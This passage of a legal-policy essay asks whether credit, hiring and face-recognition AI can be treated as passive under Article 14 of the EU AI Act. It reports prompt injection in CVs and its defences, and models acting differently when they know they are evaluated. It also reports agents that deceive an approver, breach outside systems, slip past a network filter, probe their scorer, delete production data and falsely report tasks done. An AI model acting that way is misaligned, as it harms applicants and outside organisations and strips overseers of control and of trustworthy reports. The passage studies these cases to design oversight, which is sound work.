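Wilson and Caliskan reported racial and gender disparities in CV retrieval in 2024, but results from older models are now a poor guide to newer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Most of the later models also favoured women.

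Llama-3.1-8B gave the two names different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The published figures imply that the decision favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points. Some of the differences may have been noise rather than bias.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate a $10,000 loan application from 0 to 100. The applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education varied, while income, debts, savings and credit score stayed the same. White men without degrees averaged 75.87 and Black women with degrees averaged 78.81. This gap of about three points would matter mainly near a cut-off. The prompt also stated the applicant's race outright, which a lender would have no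 good reason to do.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a paper by two Bank of England researchers, tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. It found no racial gap in the model's decisions, although the model's internal calculations still separated the two groups. When the researchers strengthened that difference partway through the calculation, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions, though mainly in one direction. They could also make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in a single layer. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence about a version that a vendor has since modified. These results don't show that the audited version was behaving differently for the auditor.

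Low bias can also be a sign that a model is unable to assess candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a screener, Grok-fast, that showed little demographic bias but scored zero on a test of whether it could tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

### Shortlists that change on a rerun

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two recent OpenAI models score 572 CVs seven times each, with nothing changed between runs. The five candidates with the best average scores for each job formed the reference shortlist. In a typical run, 18% of those candidates dropped out of GPT-6.1 Sol's top five, and 30% dropped out of GPT-6 Luna's. Ties at the cut-off explain part of this.

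Neither model's scores or rankings shifted significantly when the researchers added a gender, ethnicity or region of origin to the CVs. The additions changed the shortlists, but no more than one would expect from the reruns. An auditor who ran each CV once could easily mistake this random variation for discrimination, or miss discrimination because of it.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generate no text. Laya gave identical results every time, and JEV changed only 2.9% of its shortlist on a typical run. JEV's scores did show statistically significant shifts with demographic details, of at most 0.37 points out of 100. The researchers could detect such a small effect partly because JEV was so stable. An employer that wants a tool it can audit has good reason to consider a decision model, regardless of its view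 on strategic behaviour.

The order of CVs can also affect which one a model chooses. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs. Asked to choose between two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. This is a serious defect in a hiring tool, but an employer can find it by swapping the CVs and comparing the results, and nothing suggests that the defect would disappear while someone was checking.

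### Applicants and staff who steer the model

Applicants can gain an advantage, without trying to manipulate the system, by writing their CVs with the same language model the employer uses. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was in wide use and had several language models produce their own versions. The models tended to choose their own versions over the human ones, even after controlling for quality. This bias was strongest in GPT-4o. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Instructing the model to ignore who wrote the CV, or combining its choice with those of smaller models by vote, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

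Some applicants deliberately hide text in their CVs to influence screening software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see. About 1% contained such text. More than 90% of the hidden passages added things like extra skills and gave the model no instructions. This is closer to padding a CV than to taking control of the model, and it could fool an older keyword filter just as well.

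According to *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), self-promotional insertions help most when few applicants use them and the candidates are similar, and the benefit collapses once many applicants use them. The applicants are behaving strategically, like borrowers who game a credit score, but the model that ranks them can still be passive.

Roy and colleagues also tested explicit instructions placed in a CV. Without any protection, three of their four models often complied. Warning the model to treat the CV only as evidence, and marking the applicant's text to distinguish it from the employer's, sharply reduced compliance in two of those three, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply. An employer therefore has to test the defence on the model it uses.

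They also had a fictional staff member ask the models, without authority, to waive a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when they had no rules about permissions. Clear rules reduced this to about 6%, and marking the request as user text reduced it to about 1%. With both measures in place, three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorised administrator.

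The result for authorised requests is mildly encouraging for Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override the system. But an employer would be unwise to send overrides through the model, because ordinary software can move a recruiter's chosen candidate onto the shortlist without relying on the model's output.

Steering also introduces problems into the explanations that recruiters rely on. In 93 cases, an unauthorised request or an instruction in a CV reversed a model's decision, and in all 93 the stated justification had a new problem. In one example, it included the false claim that a candidate met the requirements. Recruiters would have to check the reasons against the CV, because they could miss such an error if they checked only whether the reasons supported the decision.

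Agents are open to the same kind of pressure over a longer period. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The people Claude was responding to in these trials were its customers. A recruitment agent that chats with applicants might be just as easy to persuade, even though a recruiter could still see what it had done and switch it off.

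### When oversight changes the answer

Asking a model for reasons can make it easier to oversee, but can also change its decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, although some models improved and the overall pattern was not statistically significant. If an employer asks for reasons to help recruiters review a ranking, and this changes the ranking, the output depends on the oversight and the model is not strictly passive. The assumption of passivity fails here, but harmlessly, because the employer can ask for reasons every time, in tests and in real use, so its tests cover the system it actually has.

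*Value Leakage* (2026), which studied whether models' own values skew their answers, reports a more troubling result. In an invented task about donations, adding a note that told the models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. Without the note, most models showed little sign of recognising a test, so suspicion of being tested probably didn't distort the ordinary results much. But the experiment shows that telling a model it is being tested can change its answer to the same task.

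This is enough to contradict passivity but not to show strategy, since the note may simply have made the models more careful.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found evidence closer to strategic behaviour, as models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised that someone was evaluating them. Some agents in tests have also acted directly against the people or controls overseeing them. The scenarios were artificial and did not involve loan or job applications, but they are enough to show that nobody should assume a language model is passive just because a scorecard is.

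*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that anti-bias instructions kept differences in interview rates below 2% in simple CV tests with four open-source models. With more realistic details in the prompt, the differences reached as much as 15%. The extra detail probably weakened the instructions, since the researchers changed the amount of context and not the oversight. Some models may instead have recognised the simple version as a fairness test, though the results don't show this. In either case, an employer should test the model with the prompts and documents it will really receive.

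### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

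In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person whose approval it needed, and the person refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task. Trying to win approval by deception makes sense only given how the person is likely to respond, so this agent was not passive in any useful sense.

However, the person was a maintainer of someone else's software, not an overseer AISI had assigned to the agent. AISI found no attempt by the agent to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. A model that lies to a character it believes is fictional is less alarming than one that knowingly lies to a real person, but an employer would not want to rely on that difference.

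The figures don't measure how often a hiring agent would do something similar. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left behind.

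Some of these differences are less reassuring than they look. A filter against cyberattacks would not make an agent mention a missing qualification in a candidate summary. AISI also says agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

The pressure of the task seems to matter more. An agent can always rank 40 applicants, so it has little reason to look for a way around anyone. But if the logistics company tells its recruitment agent to fill 30 posts by Friday with licensed forklift drivers, and only 12 applicants have a licence, the agent can't meet the target honestly. It also needs a recruiter's approval and controls what that recruiter reads. This is much closer to AISI's exercise, and a busy manager might give such an instruction without thinking about it.

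The AISI incident is weak evidence about a model that only returns a credit score, because such a model has no tools, takes one step and has no target to meet. The results on test recognition apply to it more directly, but nothing in the credit experiments suggests that it has a goal that would favour one score over another.

### The missing experiment

None of the hiring and credit experiments described here was designed to test for strategic behaviour, so they neither confirm nor refute the assumption that language models are passive in these jobs. Other studies may have tested for it.

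An employer could run a good test with its own recruitment agent and a few hundred old applications, each lacking a required qualification. The agent would summarise each application for a recruiter. For a random half, the employer would mention in the agent's instructions that recruiters compare the stated qualifications with the CV, and for the rest, that they compare only the dates of employment. It would then count how often the summaries in each group state that the qualification is missing.

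A difference between the halves would not be enough, because an agent might innocently write more about whatever the recruiter seems to care about. The employer would therefore repeat the whole test with a hiring target that the agent can meet only if unqualified people get through. These invented results would point to strategy:

| Summaries that admit the missing qualification | Recruiters check qualifications | Recruiters check only dates |
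|---|---|---|
| No hiring target | 95% | 90% |
| Hiring target | 94% | 60% |

Innocent emphasis could explain the 5-point drop in the first row, but it is hard to explain the 34-point drop that way when the agent has something to gain from the omission. A passive agent would show no difference between the columns in either row, though it might well write worse summaries when it has a target.

For a model that returns only a score, the simpler test of comparing scores with and without a notice of human review would be a reasonable start, but the scores are noisy, so it takes many runs. Ul Haq and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV typically had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of one point at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need about 265 runs with the notice and 265 without. With GPT-6.1 Sol,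 whose standard deviation was 1.4 points, it would need about 32 of each.

The test should use real applications, lawfully and after the hiring has finished, so that no candidate is affected. With artificial CVs, the agent might detect the test in every condition and behave equally well in all of them. It would also help to put the information about recruiters where the agent would normally find it, such as in a staff handbook, because a notice at the top of the prompt is itself a hint of an experiment.

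## Deployed systems and recorded incidents

How much the untested behaviour of language models matters depends on which systems banks, employers and police forces use. Read empirically, the scope premise is a claim about the systems in use, and the evidence for it is much stronger in credit and biometrics than in hiring.

Products differ in how much they do. Some only return a score, while others rank people and recommend a few. Still others gather information and contact people, or act on the outcome, for example by rejecting an applicant.

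### Credit

Supervisors' evidence on credit mostly supports the defence. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported in November 2025 that no banks had told it they used generative AI for credit scoring. The banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons, and relied on established machine learning alongside traditional models. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) also lists credit scoring among banks' uses of AI, and gives the benefit as more accurate prediction from large amounts of data. These are plain scoring tools, although the ECB's finding is a year old and depends on what banks chose to report.

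The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed a wider range of firms and uses. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making. These included the 13% of all uses that were semi-autonomous and the 2% that were fully autonomous. The figures cover much more than lending. They also don't show how many of the uses were agents, because a scorecard that refuses loans without review makes automated decisions too. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says that a new survey is under way.

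Financial firms are already using AI agents. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CCAF, describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative and agentic systems. In a global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, and about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62% of firms had deployed agents. The figures probably differ because the two surveys used different definitions of an agent or covered different kinds of firm.

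Few of these agents seem to decide who gets a loan. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), an industry report on generative and agentic AI, documents live deployments under headings for fraud and financial crime, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments, but has no heading for consumer lending. The typical finance agent that Nannini and colleagues describe reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments. These tasks do not make it high-risk.

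A bank might keep its scorecard but buy an agent that collects payslips, emails applicants about missing documents and fills in the file that the scorecard reads. The scorecard would be as passive as before, but the agent could influence the score by what it put in the file. The Commission's draft guidelines would probably treat the two as one high-risk system.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

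A tool that only returns a score can still determine the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A lender refused a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency about its data and method. SCHUFA described the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

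The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain the score, and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency would not owe the applicant that explanation.

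Nothing in the case suggests that SCHUFA's scores depended on who was checking them, so the judgment does not challenge the premise that the system is passive. It does weaken the idea that a scoring tool merely informs a person who then decides. The Court set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. A bank whose loan officers often depart from the score could reasonably argue that it does not draw strongly on it, but would need good records of their decisions to prove this.

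### Hiring

Hiring has a wider range of products. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, offers Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting. Its main results are "strong", "good", "fair" and "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post about the company's court filings, describes two other Workday features. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider again.

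Newer products resemble the recruitment agent in earlier examples. LinkedIn introduced its Hiring Assistant in October 2024 and says it turns a recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, looks for suitable people and drafts messages to them. The same year, Workday announced a Recruiter Agent to find candidates, contact them and help schedule interviews. Vendors' descriptions show that such agents are on sale, but they are weak evidence of how many employers use them or how closely recruiters check the agents' work.

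According to Workday's filings, more than 11,500 organisations use its software, some of them only for tasks such as payroll. The filings also show that, among the employers covered by applicants' statements in a lawsuit against the company, 112 had switched on at least one of the three features above and nearly 500 had not, so fewer than one in five had done so. Workday benefits from a low figure and the employers are not a random sample, but the count is a reason not to treat every Workday customer as a user of its AI.

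### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley brought the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and other applicants claim that Workday's tools disadvantage people by race, sex, age and disability. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the company replies that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control.

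Judge Rita Lin declined to dismiss the case on this ground. She found it plausible that software that recommends some candidates and rejects others is "participating in the decision-making process". In her 2025 order she added that such participation covers more than automatic rejection, so the claim could proceed even if an employer had to play some part in every refusal. She ruled only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, and did not decide whether they were true.

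American law also allows the applicants to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court accepted in a June 2026 ruling that such an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination. A vendor that sells only scores could therefore be liable even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

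One applicant in the case, who survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from employment gaps or medical leave. The loan officer had a similar problem with job gaps, but she could correct her scorecard because she knew that a gap had lowered the score. A recruiter who sees only the word "low" may not know that there is anything to correct.

The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those about the tools' effects. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together, and more than 15,000 joined. The applicants asked for class status on their wider claims in September 2026 (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group. Judge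 Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

None of the claims concerns software that reacts to oversight, and a passive tool could do everything the applicants allege. Their case for suing together depends partly on the tools behaving consistently, because they argue, by Duane Morris' account, that the tools apply common screening logic across employers. Workday replies that each customer configures its features differently, which is also possible with a passive tool.

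### Face recognition

The face recognition systems tested in official evaluations are scoring tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs developers' software on photographs the developers have not seen. The software converts each face into a set of numbers, compares the sets and returns a similarity score. For a database search, it returns a list of candidates with their scores.

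In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), NIST's Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka examined 189 algorithms and found that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Such errors can do serious harm, but anyone who repeats the test will find them again. However, a developer may submit a prototype instead of the version it sells, so a police force should also test the software it has bought.

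Live face recognition scans a crowd and alerts an officer when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. The UK's National Physical Laboratory evaluated the system used by two British police forces in 2023. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and a match threshold of 0.6, the system falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, a crowd of 60,000 would produce around ten false alerts, and officers would have to decide each time whether to stop the person.

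A vendor could build an agent that uses a matcher to search a database, then collects the candidates' records and drafts a report for an investigator. NIST's results would cover only the matcher. There is little public evidence that such agents are in use, but police forces have reasons not to publicize their methods.

The products and uses described so far compare as follows.

| What the system does | Credit | Hiring | Biometrics |
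|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a score | SCHUFA's score; banks' own models | Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight | Comparison of two photographs |
| Ranks and recommends | Recommendation to grant or refuse a loan | Fetch | Candidate list from a database; watchlist alert |
| Gathers data and contacts people | No clear example | LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant; Workday's Recruiter Agent | No clear example |
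| Acts on the outcome | Refusal below a cut-off without review | Automatic rejection, as alleged in *Mobley* | Border gate that opens after a match |

The assumption that the system is passive is weakest in hiring, where companies openly sell AI agents to choose candidates or do related work. Some credit and biometric systems also act on the outcome, but these can be simple scoring tools connected to an automatic rule.

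### What developers disclose about agents

An employer will often find little published evidence of how an agent behaves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, drawing on public sources and correspondence with developers. It covers eight kinds of safety information for each agent, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries had no public information. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing.

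The index covers general-purpose products available by the end of 2025. It leaves out specialised agents, so it contains no dedicated hiring or lending product. It is still relevant to recruitment because 11 of the 30 agents are advertised for automating work across business functions such as personnel, sales and support. Among the 13 business platforms, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

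Staufer and colleagues also looked for controls like those in Article 14. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that could run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. An employer with such a platform might have to halt its payroll agent to stop a recruitment agent from sending rejections. Once a business has set up an agent, an event such as a new email may also trigger it, and it may then work with nobody involved.

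An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so a developer may have run tests and kept the results private. Private results don't help a small employer, which needs to see them before it buys. Almost all the agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those companies publish far more about safety. But only four agents had their own published safety report, separate from the tests of the underlying model.

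### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, agents running on models from two of these companies broke into other organisations' systems. The largest known case began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported on the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

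METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This comes close to strategic behaviour, because an agent that learns how it is scored can adjust its work to suit the scorer. However, the scorer was not a human overseer, and the exercise had little in common with hiring.

OpenAI was also slow to discover what its agents had done. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A stop button would have been little use before then, because nobody at the company knew they had a reason to use it.

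Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

These incidents happened during developers' own evaluations and training, and none of the agents was assessing borrowers, screening applicants or matching faces. Several were doing cybersecurity exercises, where an agent may be assigned to break into one computer but wrongly break into another. The incidents are strong evidence that some current agents exceed their permissions and that the people running them can fail to notice. Like the UK AI Security Institute's tests, they provide little evidence about hiring agents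 and even less about credit scores.

### Why the absence of reports proves little

No comparable incident in credit, hiring or biometrics seems to have become public. That is unsurprising for traditional scorecards, which cannot break into anything or adapt to a reviewer. The lack of reports is much less reassuring for hiring agents.

The victim of the July attack had security staff who could see that someone had broken in. But a job applicant whom an agent misrepresents receives an ordinary rejection, and the recruiter sees a plausible summary and may never compare it with the CV. Even in *Mobley*, after years of litigation, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people who joined the case. A Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, cites experts who think lawsuits over such tools may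 be rare because many applicants don't know that employers use them.

Companies may also withhold their own tests. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday did not have to give the applicants its bias-testing data because legal privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the data show that the tools are fair.

A lack of reported incidents may be only weak evidence that none happened. Suppose hiring agents had seriously misled recruiters on ten separate occasions, and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each case had a 50% chance instead, that figure would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows how likely a real case is to become public, but the chance is probably low as long as providers of high-risk systems have no duty under the Act to report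 serious incidents.

Once that duty applies, it should help most with visible failures, such as an agent that sends hundreds of rejections by mistake. A misleading summary will still go unreported unless someone notices that it is misleading. Employers that use a hiring agent should therefore regularly compare a random sample of the agent's summaries with the original applications.

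## Legal analyses of agents under Article 14

Few banks seem to let agents handle loan decisions yet, but a bank that already has a scorecard could add an agent fairly easily. Suppose the loan officer's bank builds an agent on another company's language model. The agent asks applicants for payslips and bank statements, fills in the scorecard's three inputs, requests the score, and asks for more information when something is missing. If the predicted risk of default is above 20%, it sends the applicant a refusal.

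The agent and the scorecard would probably count as one high-risk system, with the bank as both provider and deployer. From December 2027 the bank will have to make sure that people can oversee the whole system.

One applicant's employer changed its name in March. The agent treated her payslips from before and after the change as evidence of two jobs, couldn't find one for April, and recorded an employment gap. It asked her about the gap, got no reply for two days, then requested the score and sent a refusal on Friday evening. The scorecard correctly calculated a score of 26.9% from the incorrect file. Without the gap, the score would have been about 10%.

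### Article 14(4) with and without the agent

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do. All of them become harder once the bank adds the agent.

| Overseers must be able to | Scorecard alone | Scorecard and agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Read three weights; compare forecasts with later defaults | Also know how the agent reads documents, whom it asks for more, and when it stops asking |
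| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Check the score against the payslips | Check it against a file that the agent prepared |
| (c) Interpret the output | 26.9% means that about 27 in 100 similar borrowers default | The same, but only if the agent records facts as staff did in the old files |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant the loan before any refusal goes out | Reverse a refusal that the applicant has already received |
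| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Stop using the scorecard | Halt the agent with many applications half finished |

Monitoring becomes harder partly because the agent affects which applicants get scored. If it asks self-employed applicants for extra documents three times as often as employees, many of them may give up. Those who give up never receive a refusal, so a bank that monitors only refusals will not notice the problem.

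Automation bias may be the biggest problem. The loan officer caught the scorecard's earlier mistake about a job gap because she had payslips that were produced independently of the scorecard. If she now reads the agent's summary of those payslips instead, she is checking the agent's work against something the agent wrote. Yet Gardhouse et al. and Baum et al. both omit item (b), which covers automation bias, from their discussions of Article 14(4).

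The meaning of the score can also change even if no one changes the scorecard. For example, staff may have recorded a job gap only if it lasted at least two months, while the agent records every gap. The scorecard then applies a weight learned from long gaps to short ones, so its forecasts for applicants with short gaps are likely to be too high.

An agent would cause all of these difficulties even if it treated every file the same way, whether or not anyone was checking.

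### Can the officer follow and undo what the agent does?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that overseers can follow, halt or reverse what an agent does. They point out that someone must specify in advance which events trigger an automatic kill-switch, which is hard for agents in novel situations. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which they say deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage.

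The credit agent is a much easier case. It does the same few things for every applicant, so the bank can choose triggers for intervention, such as twice the usual number of refusals in a day. The bank can also define a safe state in which no letters go out, deadlines stop running and staff take over the open files. An applicant may take a more expensive loan elsewhere before staff correct a wrong refusal, but the bank can prevent this by holding every refusal until an officer approves it. The objection about reversibility is therefore much stronger for agents that delete data or move money.

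The objection about following the agent's behaviour is stronger. An officer who can block any refusal still has to know which ones to block, and she may not be able to tell from the agent's summary.

Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. This depends on how many of the agent's actions need human review. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a month, refuses 300, and has an officer spend ten minutes on each refusal, including a look at the original payslips. The reviews take 50 hours. If staff used to spend 40 minutes on every application, the agent still saves them more than 600 hours a month. This arrangement would save far less time with Baum and colleagues' correspondence agent, because any of its replies might matter.

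The bank might be tempted to cut the ten minutes per refusal to one. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented. An officer who approves 300 refusals at a minute each would be in roughly that position.

A different problem could arise if the bank bought the agent from a software firm. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes providers specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly make deployers carry them out. Baum and colleagues read the deployer's duties more broadly, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Their reading seems better when the instructions are specific. For example, a bank that lets the agent send refusals alone is not following instructions that require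 an officer to approve every refusal. But the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues describe remains if the firm asks only for "appropriate oversight".

### Constraints outside the model

Nannini and colleagues take the possibility of strategic behaviour more seriously than most legal authors. They attribute evasion both to training that rewards a model for getting past graders and to the text from which a language model learns. That text contains many examples of people, organisations and AI systems evading oversight, which the model may reproduce. They conclude that a provider cannot guarantee good behaviour through instructions, because the tendency to evade oversight is a product of the model's training, "not of its deployment configuration".

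This goes a little too far, since configuration clearly affects how models behave. In Roy and colleagues' hiring tests, clear rules about permissions cut compliance with unauthorised requests from 65% to about 6%. But 6% is still far too high for a bank that needs a guarantee, so the practical conclusion still holds. Nannini and colleagues want the constraints placed outside the model, where its output cannot change them.

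The bank could set its mail server to block any refusal from the credit agent that an officer has not approved, and give the agent no access to the approval system. This would work equally well whether or not the agent was passive, so the bank would no longer need to assume passivity for that one action.

The bank would still need a similar constraint on the information behind the approval. The agent can't send the refusal, but it can leave the employer's change of name out of its summary, and the officer may then approve the refusal. It would help if ordinary software fetched the original payslips and showed them next to the summary. Nannini and colleagues also report a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents said they had completed tasks when the underlying systems showed otherwise. So if the agent reports that it asked an applicant for a missing document, the bank should check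 the mail server's log.

Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, which suggests that the bank needs such measures. Under this rule, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people unless a human oversees it. The credit agent combines all three, because applicants supply the documents, the documents contain their finances, and the agent sends the refusals. Hidden instructions in a document could therefore do real damage.

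#### Choosing which cases need a person

Nannini and colleagues say the system should work out before each action who must approve it and how closely that person must check it, rather than only follow a list of forbidden actions. Their example is an agent that requests a credit score and gets a result near the cut-off, where a wrong outcome is more likely. They read Article 14 as requiring this assessment, and say that no existing infrastructure provides it.

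Article 14 does not clearly require cases to be sorted. It requires oversight commensurate with the risks, so a bank whose officers properly reviewed every refusal might comply without any sorting.

The example also shows that a sorting rule can easily miss the important cases. The applicant with the renamed employer scored 26.9%, almost seven points above the cut-off, so a rule that selected only scores near the cut-off might not have sent her refusal to the officer. A better rule would test whether the decision depends on any single fact that the agent took from a document. Ordinary software could recalculate the risk without the recorded gap, which would lower it to about 10%, and send the case to the officer.

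### When one agent coordinates others

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue that oversight should shift to the "orchestration layer", the part of a system that coordinates several agents. Companies often prefer a few narrow agents to one broad one because narrow agents are cheaper to build, test and reuse. The bank might have one agent read documents, another write to applicants, and a third assign the work and decide what happens next.

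Hacker and Holweg list eight coordinating tasks, including passing information between agents, settling disagreements, sending easy work to cheaper models, and having a "reviewer" agent check the results. Some of these tasks can make oversight harder. The bank might use a cheaper model to read payslips in busy weeks, so what an applicant's file contains could depend on when she applied. A reviewer agent that runs on the same model as the document agent might repeat its misreading of a payslip.

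The coordinator can also pause for human approval when the stakes are high or confidence is low. If a language model rates its own confidence, those ratings effectively determine which cases the officer sees. She could carefully examine every case she received and never see the applicant with the renamed employer, because the coordinator's confidence about the gap was high. Article 14 would be hard to satisfy under this arrangement even with a passive coordinator, and much harder if the coordinator were not passive.

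Hacker and Holweg explain that an agent uses a language model to choose its actions, so its choices can vary between runs, but the calls that carry out those actions generally follow fixed formats. The bank can therefore put its pausing rule in ordinary software where these calls are made, so that every refusal waits for approval, regardless of the coordinator's confidence. Nannini and colleagues would also put the rule there.

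For contracts, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its risk. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. The traffic light system would suit the bank's oversight too. The agent could collect documents freely, ask applicants a limited number of questions, and send refusals only with approval.

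### Rules written before the agent acts

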